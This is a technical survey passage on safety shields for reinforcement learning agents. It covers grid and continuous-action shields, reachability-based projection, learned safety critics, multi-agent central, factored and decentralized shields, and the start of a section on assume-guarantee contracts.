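For example, suppose a car moves along a row of cells and can change its speed by at most one cell per step. It has just moved from cell 10 to cell 14, so its speed is 4. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it will move to cells 17, 19 and 20 before it stops. If there is a wall in cell 20, the car can no longer avoid hitting it, although a car parked in cell 14 would be safe. A shield that observes only the current cell cannot distinguish these two cars.

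Cano and colleagues prove that a maximally permissive shield for a limit of order k needs to remember only k positions, including the current one, because the possible next position supplies the last value in the formula. They also prove that some problems of order k cannot be solved with less memory. In their counterexample, the environment reveals a 0 or a 1, and the agent then passes through k − 1 identical cells before it has to repeat the number. By then, a shield that remembers only k − 1 positions no longer has the number in its memory.

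Remembering past positions increases the number of cases, much as adding dimensions does. A road with 100 positions has 100 million sequences of four positions. But if a car can reach only five positions from each one, at most 12,500 of these sequences can occur, and the program can ignore the rest.

The program can save more work by handling the limits one at a time. It first finds the positions from which the car can avoid the wall, then adds the speed limit, then the acceleration limit, and so on. At each stage it discards every sequence that already fails at a lower order. This produces the same shield as handling all the limits at once.

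On a grid of 471 by 121 positions with limits up to order 4, the stepwise method took 19 seconds, while handling all the limits at once took 48. The standard method, which stores k + 1 positions, did not finish within a minute. The lower-order limits had removed about 90 per cent of the sequences. Where they removed few or none, the stepwise method was sometimes slightly slower. In simulations, the vehicles drove more slowly and turned less sharply as the researchers added higher-order limits.

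The theorems concern movement between grid positions, and the researchers leave the effect on the underlying continuous motion to future work. If cells are 1 metre wide and a step lasts one second, the speed calculated from the cells can differ from the car's true average speed by almost 1 metre per second. The car can also exceed its average speed within a step.

### A hypersonic aircraft

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies a grid shield to a simulated aircraft that cruises at 35 kilometres altitude and 2,500 metres per second. The state consists of the aircraft's altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass, which falls as it burns fuel. The agent chooses among 20 combinations of throttle and angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the air.

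The shield must keep air pressure, heating and the load on the aircraft below fixed limits, and its speed between 4 and 15 times the speed of sound. Rastgoftar divides the states into about 10,000 cells and uses backward marking to find the safe actions in each. The resulting pre-shield stays active during and after training.

In Rastgoftar's simulated flight, the aircraft starts on a flight path that is too steep. It returns to its normal range of altitude, speed and angle without breaking any of the hard limits.

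Rastgoftar describes safety as guaranteed, but the argument applies only to the grid. The program simulates each action from a single representative state per cell, so every action appears to have one outcome. From elsewhere in the cell, the same action could take the aircraft to a different cell than the simulation predicts, including one the program has marked unsafe.

The grid is also coarse, since 10,000 cells in four dimensions means only about ten divisions per dimension. If an action moves the aircraft by a small fraction of a cell, the representative state stays in its own cell, so in the program's model the agent can repeat the action forever. In reality, many small moves in the same direction could carry the aircraft past a limit. Uppaal Coshy reduces this risk by placing some samples at the edges of each cell, where even a small move can cross into the next one.

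## Correcting continuous actions: projection onto a safe set and realizable shields

The grid shields make the states finite, but their agents still choose from a short list of actions. Many machines have controls that can take any value in a range, such as a steering angle or a motor's thrust, and a shield cannot check infinitely many values one by one. Rounding the values to a grid helps little, since three controls with 100 values each give a million combinations to check in every state. A shield can instead replace an unsafe action with the nearest action that still lets the agent stay safe.

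Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall and approaches it at 4 metres per second. It can brake at up to 2 m/s², and it has to choose an acceleration a for the next second. In that second it travels 4 + a/2 metres and reaches a speed of 4 + a. Stopping from that speed takes another (4 + a)²/4 metres. The car can therefore still stop in time only if

4 + a/2 + (4 + a)²/4 ≤ 10.

This simplifies to a² + 10a − 8 ≤ 0, so a can be at most √33 − 5 ≈ 0.74. The shield leaves a proposal of 0.5 unchanged and cuts a proposal of 1.5 to 0.74.

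With a = 2, the car would not hit the wall within the second either, but it would end the second 5 metres from the wall at 6 metres per second and need 9 metres to stop. Even the permitted 0.74 leaves no spare distance, so the car must brake fully from the next second on.

### Masking, replacement and projection

A pre-shield for continuous actions has to give the agent the whole set of safe actions. For the braking car this is easy, because the set is the interval from −2 to 0.74. But the set often has a complicated shape that is hard to compute, as Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*. If an obstacle is straight ahead, for example, the safe steering angles form two separate ranges, one for passing on the left and one on the right.

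A post-shield only has to find one safe action. It can use replacement, which substitutes any safe action, such as full braking, or projection, which substitutes the safe action nearest to the proposed one. If the car's proposed action is 0.8, replacement with full braking gives −2 and projection gives 0.74. Kochdumper and colleagues prefer projection because a very different action may keep the agent from completing its task. But Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) report in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that replacement performed best in the benchmark tests of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

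Some recent shields replace the actions they reject. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), a drone may take an action if every state it could lead to avoids the obstacles and lets the drone return to its current, safe state. Otherwise, a replacement controller chooses the action. A shield can also correct an action's timing. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruise control with a finite list of commands, which the shield can delay, drop or insert at any moment between two time steps. In one example, the shield delays an acceleration command by 0.29 seconds, until the gap to the car ahead has grown to 100 metres.

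The idea of a set from which an agent can still stay safe comes from control theory. In 2017, Jaime Fisac and colleagues let a learning controller act freely inside such a set and switched to a safe controller at its edge. They computed the set with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from the unsafe states, much as the marking in a safety game does. Kochdumper and colleagues note that this method needs a grid over the state space, so it scales as badly as the grid shields.

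In 2018, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer instead used a theorem prover, a program for constructing and checking proofs. An engineer proves once that a controller obeying some condition never causes a collision, whatever the distance, speed or braking force. A monitor then checks each of the agent's actions against the condition, which could be a general form of the braking inequality. This method needs no grid, but someone has to find the condition and often has to guide the proof.

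### Computing where every action could lead

Kochdumper and colleagues' shield needs the system's equations of motion and bounds on disturbances and measurement errors. From these it computes the reachable set, which contains every state the system could reach within a short time. It computes this set for all actions at once and records which action leads to which part of the set.

The method describes reachable sets with zonotopes. A zonotope is defined by a centre and several vectors called generators. Each of its points is the centre plus the sum of the generators, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Boxes and parallelograms are zonotopes. All zonotopes are convex, but nonlinear motion can make a reachable set nonconvex. A polynomial zonotope can represent nonconvex sets because it also allows products and powers of the factors.

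The braking car gives a one-dimensional example. Suppose its acceleration can lie between −2 and 2, and write it as a = 2α, with α between −1 and 1. If the car brakes fully after the first second, the total distance it travels before stopping is

8 + 5α + α² + 0.1β.

The last term stands for disturbances that can shift the stopping point by up to 10 centimetres either way, with β also between −1 and 1. The shield can choose α but not β, so it requires the distance to be at most 10 metres even when β = 1. This lowers the limit on the acceleration from 0.74 to 0.71.

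For systems with more dimensions, the shield works as follows:

1. Compute the reachable sets for a series of short time intervals up to a planning horizon. The α factors stand for the action, and the β factors for disturbances and approximation errors.
2. Find every overlap between a reachable set and an obstacle.
3. Enlarge each of these obstacles by the greatest shift the β factors could cause.
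4. Turn each enlarged obstacle into inequalities for α. An obstacle has flat faces, and a point is outside it if it lies beyond at least one of them, so α has to satisfy at least one inequality per obstacle.
5. Execute the agent's action if it satisfies these conditions. Otherwise, find the nearest α that does.

Step 5 is a mixed-integer optimisation problem because it includes a discrete choice of which face of each obstacle to pass. Such problems are NP-hard in general. A designer can save time by enclosing the curved sets in ordinary zonotopes (which makes the inequalities linear), merging similar inequalities, or computing reachable sets in advance. Each of these shortcuts can exclude some safe actions.

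The theorem guarantees that, for every disturbance within the bounds, the chosen action keeps the system out of the obstacles up to the planning horizon, but not beyond it. To extend the guarantee, Kochdumper and colleagues suggest adding a fail-safe planner that takes over when the shield finds no safe action, or requiring every plan to end in a safe stop, as in the braking example.

### Tests on a racecar, in traffic and in flight

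The researchers tested the shield on a physical model racecar about half a metre long and on several simulated systems. The times below are averages for solving the optimisation problem.

| System | State variables | Controls | Planning horizon | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model racecar | 5 | 2 | 2 s | 0.14 s |
| Car in simulated traffic | 4 | 2 | 0.8 s | 0.043 s |
| Simulated quadrotor in two dimensions | 6 | 2 | 0.5 s | 0.004 s |

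The racecar's agent had trained without the shield on four maps that differed slightly from the test course. It drove into an obstacle on its own, but avoided the obstacle and reached its goal when the shield was added. The car's top speed was half a metre per second, so it could move about 7 centimetres during each calculation. To account for such delays, the shield can start from the set of states the car might have reached by the time the calculation ends.

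In 2,000 traffic scenarios, the agent without a shield collided 10 times and reached its goal 1,907 times. With the shield, it never collided and reached its goal 1,925 times. Merging similar inequalities reduced the average time to 0.035 seconds, but the agent reached its goal in one fewer scenario.

The traffic guarantee assumes that other drivers obey the traffic rules, and its horizon is only 0.8 seconds. A car at 15 metres per second travels 12 metres in that time but needs about 14 metres to stop, even when braking at 8 m/s². The shield could therefore detect an obstacle too late to stop, so the theorem alone does not explain why there were no collisions.

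The two-dimensional quadrotor had to follow a path that ran partly through a forbidden region. An agent trained with the shield learned the task within 400,000 steps and never entered the region. An agent penalized for violations instead needed 2 million steps and still entered the region after training. Adding the shield to an agent trained without it also kept the quadrotor safe, but the flight was less smooth.

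In a fourth test, a quadrotor with ten state variables flew through 100 simulated tunnels full of obstacles. The shield changed 5,078 of its 5,760 actions (88 per cent), so it controlled much of the flight. The average change was 1.13 metres per second, a small improvement on the 1.22 of an earlier shield that searched for safe actions by random sampling.

### Proving in advance that a safe action exists

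Kochdumper and colleagues' shield may fail to find a safe action while the agent is running. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, rule this out before deployment. They write the requirements in linear temporal logic modulo theories, which extends linear temporal logic with inequalities between real numbers. A program then checks whether the specification is realizable. The specification passes only if, for every combination of the agent's observation and the shield's memory, some action satisfies it.

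For example, suppose a robot on a line must stay between 0 and 1 and must move by at least 0.6 in each step. From 0.1 it can move to 0.7, but from 0.5 every permitted move takes it outside this range, so the specification is unrealizable. A robot that starts at 0 never gets stuck, however, because it can only alternate between positions from 0 to 0.4 and positions from 0.6 to 1. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their check can be too strict in this way because it also covers situations that a shielded agent never reaches.

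The check builds on earlier work by team members Rodríguez and Sánchez. It replaces each inequality with a true-or-false variable and adds rules about which combinations of values are possible over the real numbers. Standard methods for finite specifications can then decide whether the result is realizable.

When a proposed action breaks a requirement, an optimiser searches for the nearest allowed action within a time limit. If the optimiser fails, a solver supplies any allowed action. The check guarantees that an allowed action exists, but not that the solver will find it quickly. Kim and colleagues report no run times and describe the computing time as an open problem.

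### Requirements with memory

A robot that keeps returning to the same place may never reach its goal. To prevent this, a designer can forbid the robot from returning to a region within i steps of visiting it. The specification then needs a formula for where each action leads. For a robot on a line, the obvious formula sets the current position equal to the previous position plus the previous action. But formulas that refer to earlier real values can pass unlimited information from step to step, which makes realizability undecidable in general.

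Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by making the prediction one step earlier. In their formula, if x + a lies in a region r, then the next position lies in r. The formula records only which region the robot enters, not its exact position. With finitely many regions and a fixed number of steps i, the check always finishes.

This works only if the present state and action completely determine the next values that the requirement refers to. Unlike Kochdumper and colleagues' method, it therefore can't handle unpredictable disturbances to those values. Finite systems don't have the decidability problem, so Cano and colleagues' shields for acceleration and jerk can store the last few positions.

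### A robot without a map

Kim and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated robot that must reach a target without a map. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 23 directions. In each step, the robot first turns and then moves forwards or backwards. The shield forbids a turn if an obstacle is too close on that side, and it limits each move to the free distance in the robot's path. These rules cover only the next step, which is enough for a robot that moves exactly as far as commanded and can stand still, but not for the braking car.

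Another rule prevents loops. The shield keeps a queue of recent positions, headings and actions, rounded to a grid, and stops the robot from repeating an action in the same place while the earlier one is still in the queue. If the queue is long and the grid of actions is coarse, the rule can block every action. With a queue of 100 entries, the shield got stuck in 336 of 500 test episodes on the coarsest grid, 30 on a finer one and none on the finest. However, the realizability check showed that it could get stuck even on the finest grid. The researchers ran their main experiments with settings that passed the check.

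The table shows success rates, then collision rates, over 500 runs per agent. The blind agent is expert A without its laser data. The last column shows the results with the search for the nearest safe action added, which minimised only the change in the robot's turn.

| Agent | No shield | Collision rules | With loop rule | With nearest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87% / 3% | 87% / 0% | 90% / 0% | 92% / 0% |
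| Expert B | 88% / 3% | 87% / 0% | 90% / 0% | 90% / 0% |
| Partly trained A | 77% / 1% | 76% / 0% | 79% / 0% | 80% / 0% |
| Partly trained B | 85% / 4% | 85% / 0% | 87% / 0% | 87% / 0% |
| Blind | 22% / 78% | 40% / 0% | 47% / 1% | 69% / 1% |

The collision rules alone often left the blind agent moving back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out. The loop rule helped it escape, and choosing the nearest safe action helped even more. For the other agents, success rates rose by only a few percentage points, about as much as they varied between training runs.

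The blind agent's remaining collisions show that the specification does not fully match the world. The laser beams are about 15 degrees apart, which leaves 26 centimetres between neighbouring beams at one metre, so a narrow obstacle can go undetected. Kim and colleagues suggest adding more beams. Agents they trained with an algorithm that limits collisions during learning still collided in 5 to 9 per cent of runs.

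In a second environment, four agents had to cross to the opposite side of a map while keeping a minimum distance from one another. Everything relevant was visible. The shield reduced the collision rate from 35–49 per cent to zero and raised the success rate from 53–66 per cent to at least 93 per cent.

### How projection affects learning

The shield for the braking car changes proposed accelerations of 1, 1.5 and 2 all to 0.74. All three earn the same reward, so the agent gets no sign that 1 is closer to the safe range than 2. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing and studies how it affects training.

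Many algorithms for continuous actions train two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates the value of each action, and the actor chooses an action and adjusts it in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Suppose the best acceleration is −1 and the actor proposes 1.5. A perfect critic gives every proposal above 0.74 the same value, so its estimate is flat there and gives the actor no direction in which to adjust. With several controls, the actor can still learn to move along the boundary of the safe set, but not towards it.

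A designer can instead build the shield into the actor as its last layer, so that the critic evaluates the corrected action. The critic can then assign a higher value to braking than to the shield's output of 0.74. But lowering the proposal from 1.5 to 1.4 does not change that output, so this information never reaches the rest of the actor.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both arrangements. For some algorithms with randomised policies, training is also identical throughout. With deterministic policies, building the shield into the actor usually makes the problem worse, because the shield's output is constant and passes no signal. In practice a critic is never perfectly flat, and its errors can let some useful signal through.

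The experiments covered a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and building energy management. With a deterministic policy, treating the shield as part of the environment worked clearly better than treating it as part of the actor in every task except the pendulum, where the results were similar. When the shield was part of the actor, some training runs never converged.

One remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions. If the shield is part of the actor, the designer can add this distance to the actor's training objective instead, but doing so moves proposals only as far as the boundary of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a second critic that predicts future penalties. It can move proposals into the interior of the set, where the shield is less likely to intervene later.

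With the better of these two additions, building the shield into the actor worked at least as well in all four tasks as the other arrangement did with penalties, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The comparison uses the best of four penalty strengths for each method, so a designer who cannot try several may see smaller gains. In the navigation task, where the best route runs close to obstacles, penalties slightly worsened the results of a randomised policy.

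### Learned safety critics

Projection can guarantee safety only with a model of how the system moves. For a four-legged robot on uneven ground, such a model is hard to build and reachable sets are hard to compute. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) replaces the reachable set with a prediction learned from simulated runs. Each moment in a run gets the label "safe" if the robot does not fall within the next H steps. Five neural networks learn to predict this label from the robot's state and action, and the shield relies mainly on the more pessimistic predictions.

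The shield requires that the predicted safety not fall too quickly from one step to the next. To find a correction fast, it approximates this condition near the proposed action u₀ by a linear one, g · u ≥ c, where g shows how the prediction changes with the action. If the proposal breaks the condition, the corrected action is

u = u₀ + g × (c − g · u₀) / (‖g‖² + σ²/λ).

Here σ measures how much the five networks disagree, and λ is a penalty for relaxing the condition. If the networks agree completely, the formula gives the nearest action that meets the linear condition. The more they disagree, the smaller the correction, so the shield may accept an action that breaks the condition. With the paper's setting of λ = 1,000, this matters mainly when the prediction hardly depends on the action. The formula can be computed without solving an optimisation program. During training, the policy learns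 to propose actions close to the corrected ones.

In simulations with random pushes and errors in the robot's actions, the robot completed more runs with this shield than without one or with an earlier learned shield that looked only one step ahead. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the predictions were harder to learn and often too cautious.

Kochdumper and colleagues' shield uses reachable sets to guarantee that, if the model and the bounds are correct, no collision occurs within its horizon under any permitted disturbance. Ju and colleagues' shield has no such guarantee, because it can fail whenever the networks are wrong, which is most likely in situations that were rare in training. Even if the prediction is accurate, the linear approximation may not be, especially for large corrections. The labels also record whether the robot fell under the policies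 used in training, not whether another policy could have kept it from falling.

Ju and colleagues report that their critic classified 8 per cent of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 17.6 per cent on uneven ground. The overall accuracies they report, 62 and 58 per cent, are too low to be consistent with their error rates, so the share of missed falls is uncertain. When the critic predicted a fall on flat ground, it did so 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for an earlier fall predictor.

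A shield can also learn from data and keep a statistical guarantee. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* estimates a set of states from which an agent can stay safe for N steps with a chosen probability, and gives a confidence level for the estimate. This requires strong assumptions about how the transition probabilities depend on known features of the state and action. The proof also uses an independent dataset for each of the N steps, so the confidence level does not automatically hold if the shield keeps updating the set from the same growing record while the agent learns.

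## One shield for a team and how it is split: central, factored and decentralized shields

Two warehouse robots stand on either side of a free cell. Either robot can safely move into the cell if the other stays out, but they crash if both move in. Whether one robot's move is safe depends on what the other does, so a shield for the team has to check joint actions, which combine one action from each agent.

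Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, but ten such agents have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625. The number of states also multiplies, so on a grid of 100 cells, two agents have 10,000 combinations of positions and ten agents have 10²⁰.

### The central shield

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) present what is, to their knowledge, the first method that guarantees safety while several agents learn together. Their central shield is a post-shield that treats the whole team as one player in a safety game. At each step it checks the joint action the agents propose and passes it on if it is safe. Otherwise, the shield substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' actions as possible. When both robots propose to enter the free cell, for example, it needs to stop only one of them. Each agent whose action the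 shield changes also receives a penalty.

The model behind the shield can be very coarse. In one example, a blue and an orange agent move along a row of six cells, and the model records only the distance between them. If blue is in cell 3 and stays there while orange tries to move left from cell 4, the shield makes orange stay as well. The agents still have to learn everything else about the environment, including where the rewards are.

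With a single agent, a shield preserves a learning algorithm's guarantee of finding the best permitted policy. Most algorithms for several agents have no such guarantee, because each agent's environment changes as the others learn. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore rely on experiments to show how shields affect learning.

### The factored shield

The cost of computing a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. To avoid this, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also designed a factored shield, which divides the map into areas and gives each area its own shield. A shield belongs to its area and not to any agent, so agents join and leave it as they move. In each time step, the method works as follows:

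1. Factorization: a program assigns each agent to the shield of the area it is in. If the agent's action would take it across a border, the program also assigns it to the shield on the other side. The move then counts as "leave" for the first shield and "join" for the second.
2. Shielding: each shield checks the actions of its agents together and replaces unsafe ones with a default safe action, such as staying put.
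3. Coordination: an agent crosses a border only if both shields accept the move. Otherwise it takes the default action.

In the row of six cells, one shield could monitor cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. If blue stays in cell 3 and orange tries to move there from cell 4, the second shield allows orange to leave but the first blocks it from entering, so orange stays in cell 4.

By the time of this refusal, the second shield has already approved the other moves in its area. If it had let a third agent enter cell 4 because orange was about to leave, the two would now collide. Each shield must therefore keep other agents out of an occupied cell until its occupant has left, because any request to leave may fail. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues prove that, with this precaution, the shields together enforce the specification.

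The size of each shield depends on how many agents it can handle at once, not on the size of the team. If each agent has five moves plus "join" and "leave", a shield for two agents covers 7² = 49 combinations of actions, even in a team of ten. However, the designer has to choose by hand which area each shield covers, and agents may have to wait at the borders.

### Experiments with two and four agents

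The first tests used four grid maps on which two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. When the agents learned independently, penalizing collisions never guaranteed that they would avoid them, and on two maps a high penalty made the agents stop trying to reach their targets.

The table shows results for CQ-learning, an algorithm in which agents act independently except where they have detected conflicts. The numbers are average steps to the targets after 1,000 training episodes, with average collisions in brackets. Agents with either shield never collided.

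| Map | Shortest route | No shield | Central shield | Factored shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 (0.4) | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 (0.2) | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 (0.3) | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 (0.9) | 28.4 | 30.0 |

On three of the four maps, agents with the central shield reached their targets faster than agents without a shield. Agents with the factored shield, which divided the maps into blocks of 3 by 3 cells, were slightly slower than those with the central shield on all four maps. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe the learned policies as similar in quality, but on the MIT map the average reward was 74 with the central shield and 38 with the factored one. The agents took almost the same number of steps with either shield, so the difference probably comes from penalties for hitting walls or for actions the shield corrected.

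Their software could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps. Factored shields worked with four agents in two simulated navigation tasks. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other, while agents with factored shields never collided. The unshielded agents earned more reward in the second task.

### Shields that merge and split

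Fixed borders slow down agents that travel together. If one agent follows another across a border, the shield for the area they are leaving must allow for the possibility that the leader's crossing could fail, so the follower has to wait even when the way is clear.

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) replaces the fixed areas with shields that move with the agents. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent could reach in the next k steps. When agents come close to each other, a program merges their shields into one that checks their joint actions, and it splits this shield again when they separate. If the whole team gathers in one place, the result is a central shield, with all the computation that requires.

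In grid worlds with four agents, both factored and dynamic shields prevented all collisions, but agents with dynamic shields reached their targets in fewer steps. Xiao and colleagues also tested a continuous environment without borders, in which agents have momentum. Its state space is unbounded, so factored shields could not be computed in advance. In a task where 12 agents had to spread out to separate targets, a team trained with penalties averaged 38 collisions in testing. A team using the same algorithm with dynamic shields had none and earned slightly more reward.

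A shield that covers only the next k steps can keep the agents safe for those steps but may leave them with no safe action when a new shield replaces it. Kochdumper and colleagues' planning horizon has the same limitation. Xiao and colleagues state that every step is safe, but they do not prove that each new shield starts from a state in which the agents can still avoid a violation.

Xiao and colleagues also tried the method without a given model. They first trained a neural network on 300,000 samples of random behaviour to predict how the agents move, and the shields used its predictions. The share of steps without a collision stayed above 90 per cent as the team grew from four agents to eight, but some collisions occurred. They acknowledge that errors in the learned model can undermine the guarantee.

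### Why a central shield needs communication

All these shields compare the agents' proposals before any agent acts, so the agents need instant and reliable communication. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes another method with the same requirement, in which nearby agents exchange their planned paths for the next k steps. Melcer (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, points out that even agents with a radio link need a safe way to act during hardware failures or interference.

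*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) turns a central shield into local shields, one for each agent, that never communicate. A central shield uses two pieces of information that a single agent lacks.

Whether an agent's action is safe can depend on what the other agents are about to do. Suppose the specification requires an even number of agents to press a button. No agent can tell whether pressing it is safe without knowing how many others will press it.

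The other is the central shield's internal state, which may depend on what the other agents have just done. Suppose each agent controls a water valve and can see the flow through every valve, but not whether the other valves are open. Water sometimes fails to flow through an open valve by chance, so an agent that sees no flow through another valve can't tell whether that valve is open. It therefore may not be able to work out which state the central shield would be in.

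Local shields that work without communication must meet two conditions. Every combination of actions that the agents may choose separately must be safe, a property that Melcer and colleagues call Cartesian. Each agent must also be able to infer the shield's next state from its next observation, which makes the shield unambiguous.

### Building local shields from one safe joint action

A designer can always meet both conditions by fixing one safe joint action for every situation. The agents would then have no freedom to learn anything, but Melcer and colleagues use this solution as a starting point. For every state of the central shield and every possible observation, their algorithm does the following:

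1. Pick any joint action that the central shield allows, and let each agent take its part of it.
2. Take one further action of one agent, and combine it with every action the other agents may already take.
3. Allow the action if the central shield permits all these combinations and the agents can still identify the shield's next state. Otherwise, reject it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every action of every agent.

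Suppose the two robots with a free cell between them can each wait or move in four directions, and there are no walls nearby. The central shield allows 24 of the 25 joint actions, all except the one in which both robots enter the free cell. The algorithm might start with both robots waiting. It can then add all four moves of the first robot, because the second is waiting. Next it adds three moves of the second robot but rejects the move into the free cell, because the first robot might go there too. The first robot now has five actions and the second has four, which leaves 5 × 4 = 20 joint actions.

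The first robot has right of way. Melcer compares this to drivers at a stop sign, who can cross without talking because they know in advance who goes first. A robot with priority must still leave the others at least one safe action.

Melcer and colleagues prove that, if the environment never rules out a joint action, the local shields enforce everything the central shield does and no agent gets stuck. If the central shield is Cartesian and unambiguous, the local shields allow exactly the same behaviour. Otherwise, the result depends on the first joint action and the order in which the algorithm tries the others, and no further action can be added to an agent's list without breaking one of the two conditions. The shields that Heck and colleagues build from a log similarly depend on the order of its entries.

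The method takes time proportional to the number of state and observation pairs in the central shield. But it needs that shield as input, and the shield's size tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents, so the method does not make large teams easier to shield. A more direct search for local shields may be undecidable. The method also requires all agents to see the same safety-relevant information.

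### Results without communication

The tests used the same four maps, again with two agents. Computing the central shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. One shield worked for all four maps because it depends only on the agents' relative positions.

In a second environment, the agents were two particles with momentum, and each action changed an agent's velocity. They had to swap sides without colliding or moving more than 10 units apart in either direction. In one version, the agents saw only their relative position, but the shields could still compute the relative velocity from successive positions.

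The table shows the average return with random starting positions. The last column gives violations per 100 test episodes for agents without a shield. Agents with either shield had no violations.

| Environment | Central shield | Local shields | No shield | Violations without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 78.6 | 76.1 | 83.6 | 2.0 |
| MIT | 82.6 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 0.4 |
| Pentagon | 88.4 | 80.3 | 89.1 | 0.9 |
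| SUNY | 78.1 | 73.1 | 77.3 | 0.4 |
| Momentum, velocity visible | 94.6 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 2.8 |
| Momentum, velocity hidden | 70.8 | 80.5 | 33.2 | 115.7 |

Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of shield is consistently better. Agents earned somewhat less reward with local shields on Pentagon and SUNY, where the differences are more than twice the standard error. With hidden velocity, they earned about 10 points more with local shields than with the central shield. One possible reason is that a central shield may accept or replace the same action depending on what the partner proposes, which makes the effects of an action harder to learn. A local shield always treats an action the same way in a given situation.

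Agents that train with a shield may depend on it afterwards. In the momentum task with hidden velocity, agents trained with local shields committed 235 violations per 100 episodes when the researchers switched the shields off, about twice as many as agents trained without shields. On the ISR map, agents trained with the central shield committed about 32 violations without it, compared with 2 for agents trained without a shield.

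A correct model was hard to build even for these small environments. Melcer and colleagues report that several early versions of their models contained subtle but serious bugs. A later paper by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trains a shield without a given model or specification. This reduces violations but cannot rule them out.

### What independent permissions cost

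*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a minimal example to show what a team loses when each agent has its own list of allowed actions. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. Only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe, and (1,0) earns the highest reward. For the two robots, 1 could mean entering the free cell and 0 could mean waiting.

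| Rule | Agent 1 may choose | Agent 2 may choose | Possible joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | depends on agent 2 | depends on agent 1 | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) |
| Safe against any choice by the other | 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
| Right of way for agent 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0,0), (1,0) |
| Right of way for agent 2 | 0 | 0 or 1 | (0,0), (0,1) |

If each agent's action must be safe whatever the other does, both agents can only choose 0. Agent 1 cannot choose 1 because agent 2 might also choose 1, and the same holds for agent 2. This rules out the best joint action, even though it is safe. Agent 1 could choose 1 if agent 2 were guaranteed to choose 0, which is the idea behind contracts.

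The method of Melcer and colleagues is less strict and keeps two of the three safe joint actions. But it ranks the agents without considering rewards, so it may give agent 2 priority and still lose (1,0). Independent lists cannot preserve all three, because if both agents are allowed to choose 1, they may do so at the same time.

The loss can grow with the team. If at most one of ten agents may choose 1, there are 11 safe joint actions: one where every agent chooses 0 and ten where a single agent chooses 1. Independent lists can keep at most two of them, since only one agent can have 1 on its list.

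Averages can make this loss look small. In the tests on grid maps, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions per state, and the local shields allowed 22.07. In the momentum task, the averages were 21.67 and 20.81. But agents that are far apart on a grid can't collide in the next step, so the difference comes from states in which they are close together, where coordination matters most.

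A task can become impossible if a shield must guarantee safety whatever an agent's teammates do. In Pressure Plate, one of six benchmarks that Adalat and colleagues used, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal. The specification requires the runner to have a way back until it reaches the goal. Since the other agents could step off their plates at any moment, the runner's shield has to keep it out of the doorways, so it can never reach the goal.

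In Connector, another of the benchmarks, agents lay paths across a grid, and each must stay off a route reserved for another agent. The owner of a route cannot force a teammate off it, so no shield for the owner can guarantee that the route stays clear. Adalat and colleagues found that no local shields of this strict kind exist for three of their six specifications, including these two. Shields with a fixed right of way can still exist in such cases, because the algorithm that builds them starts from a joint action the central shield allows.

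## Local shields that rely on other agents' promises: assume-guarantee contracts

A driver can keep a safe distance from the car in front but cannot stop the car behind from running into them. If every car in a line needs its own shield that keeps it out of every crash, whatever the other cars do, most of these shields cannot exist. They become possible if each car promises to keep a safe distance from the car ahead and the other cars' shields can rely on that promise.

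This is an example of assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists developed to verify parallel programs. Each component guarantees something about its own behaviour as long as its assumption about its surroundings holds. For a team of agents, a contract gives each agent one promise, and the promises together must imply the team's specification. Each shield then has to enforce only its own agent's promise. It may ignore situations that could arise only if another agent broke a promise.

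### When promises depend on each other

If two agents each keep their promise only because the other does, the promises may prove nothing. Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) shows this with two small programs that share the variables c and d, both initially 0. One repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d.

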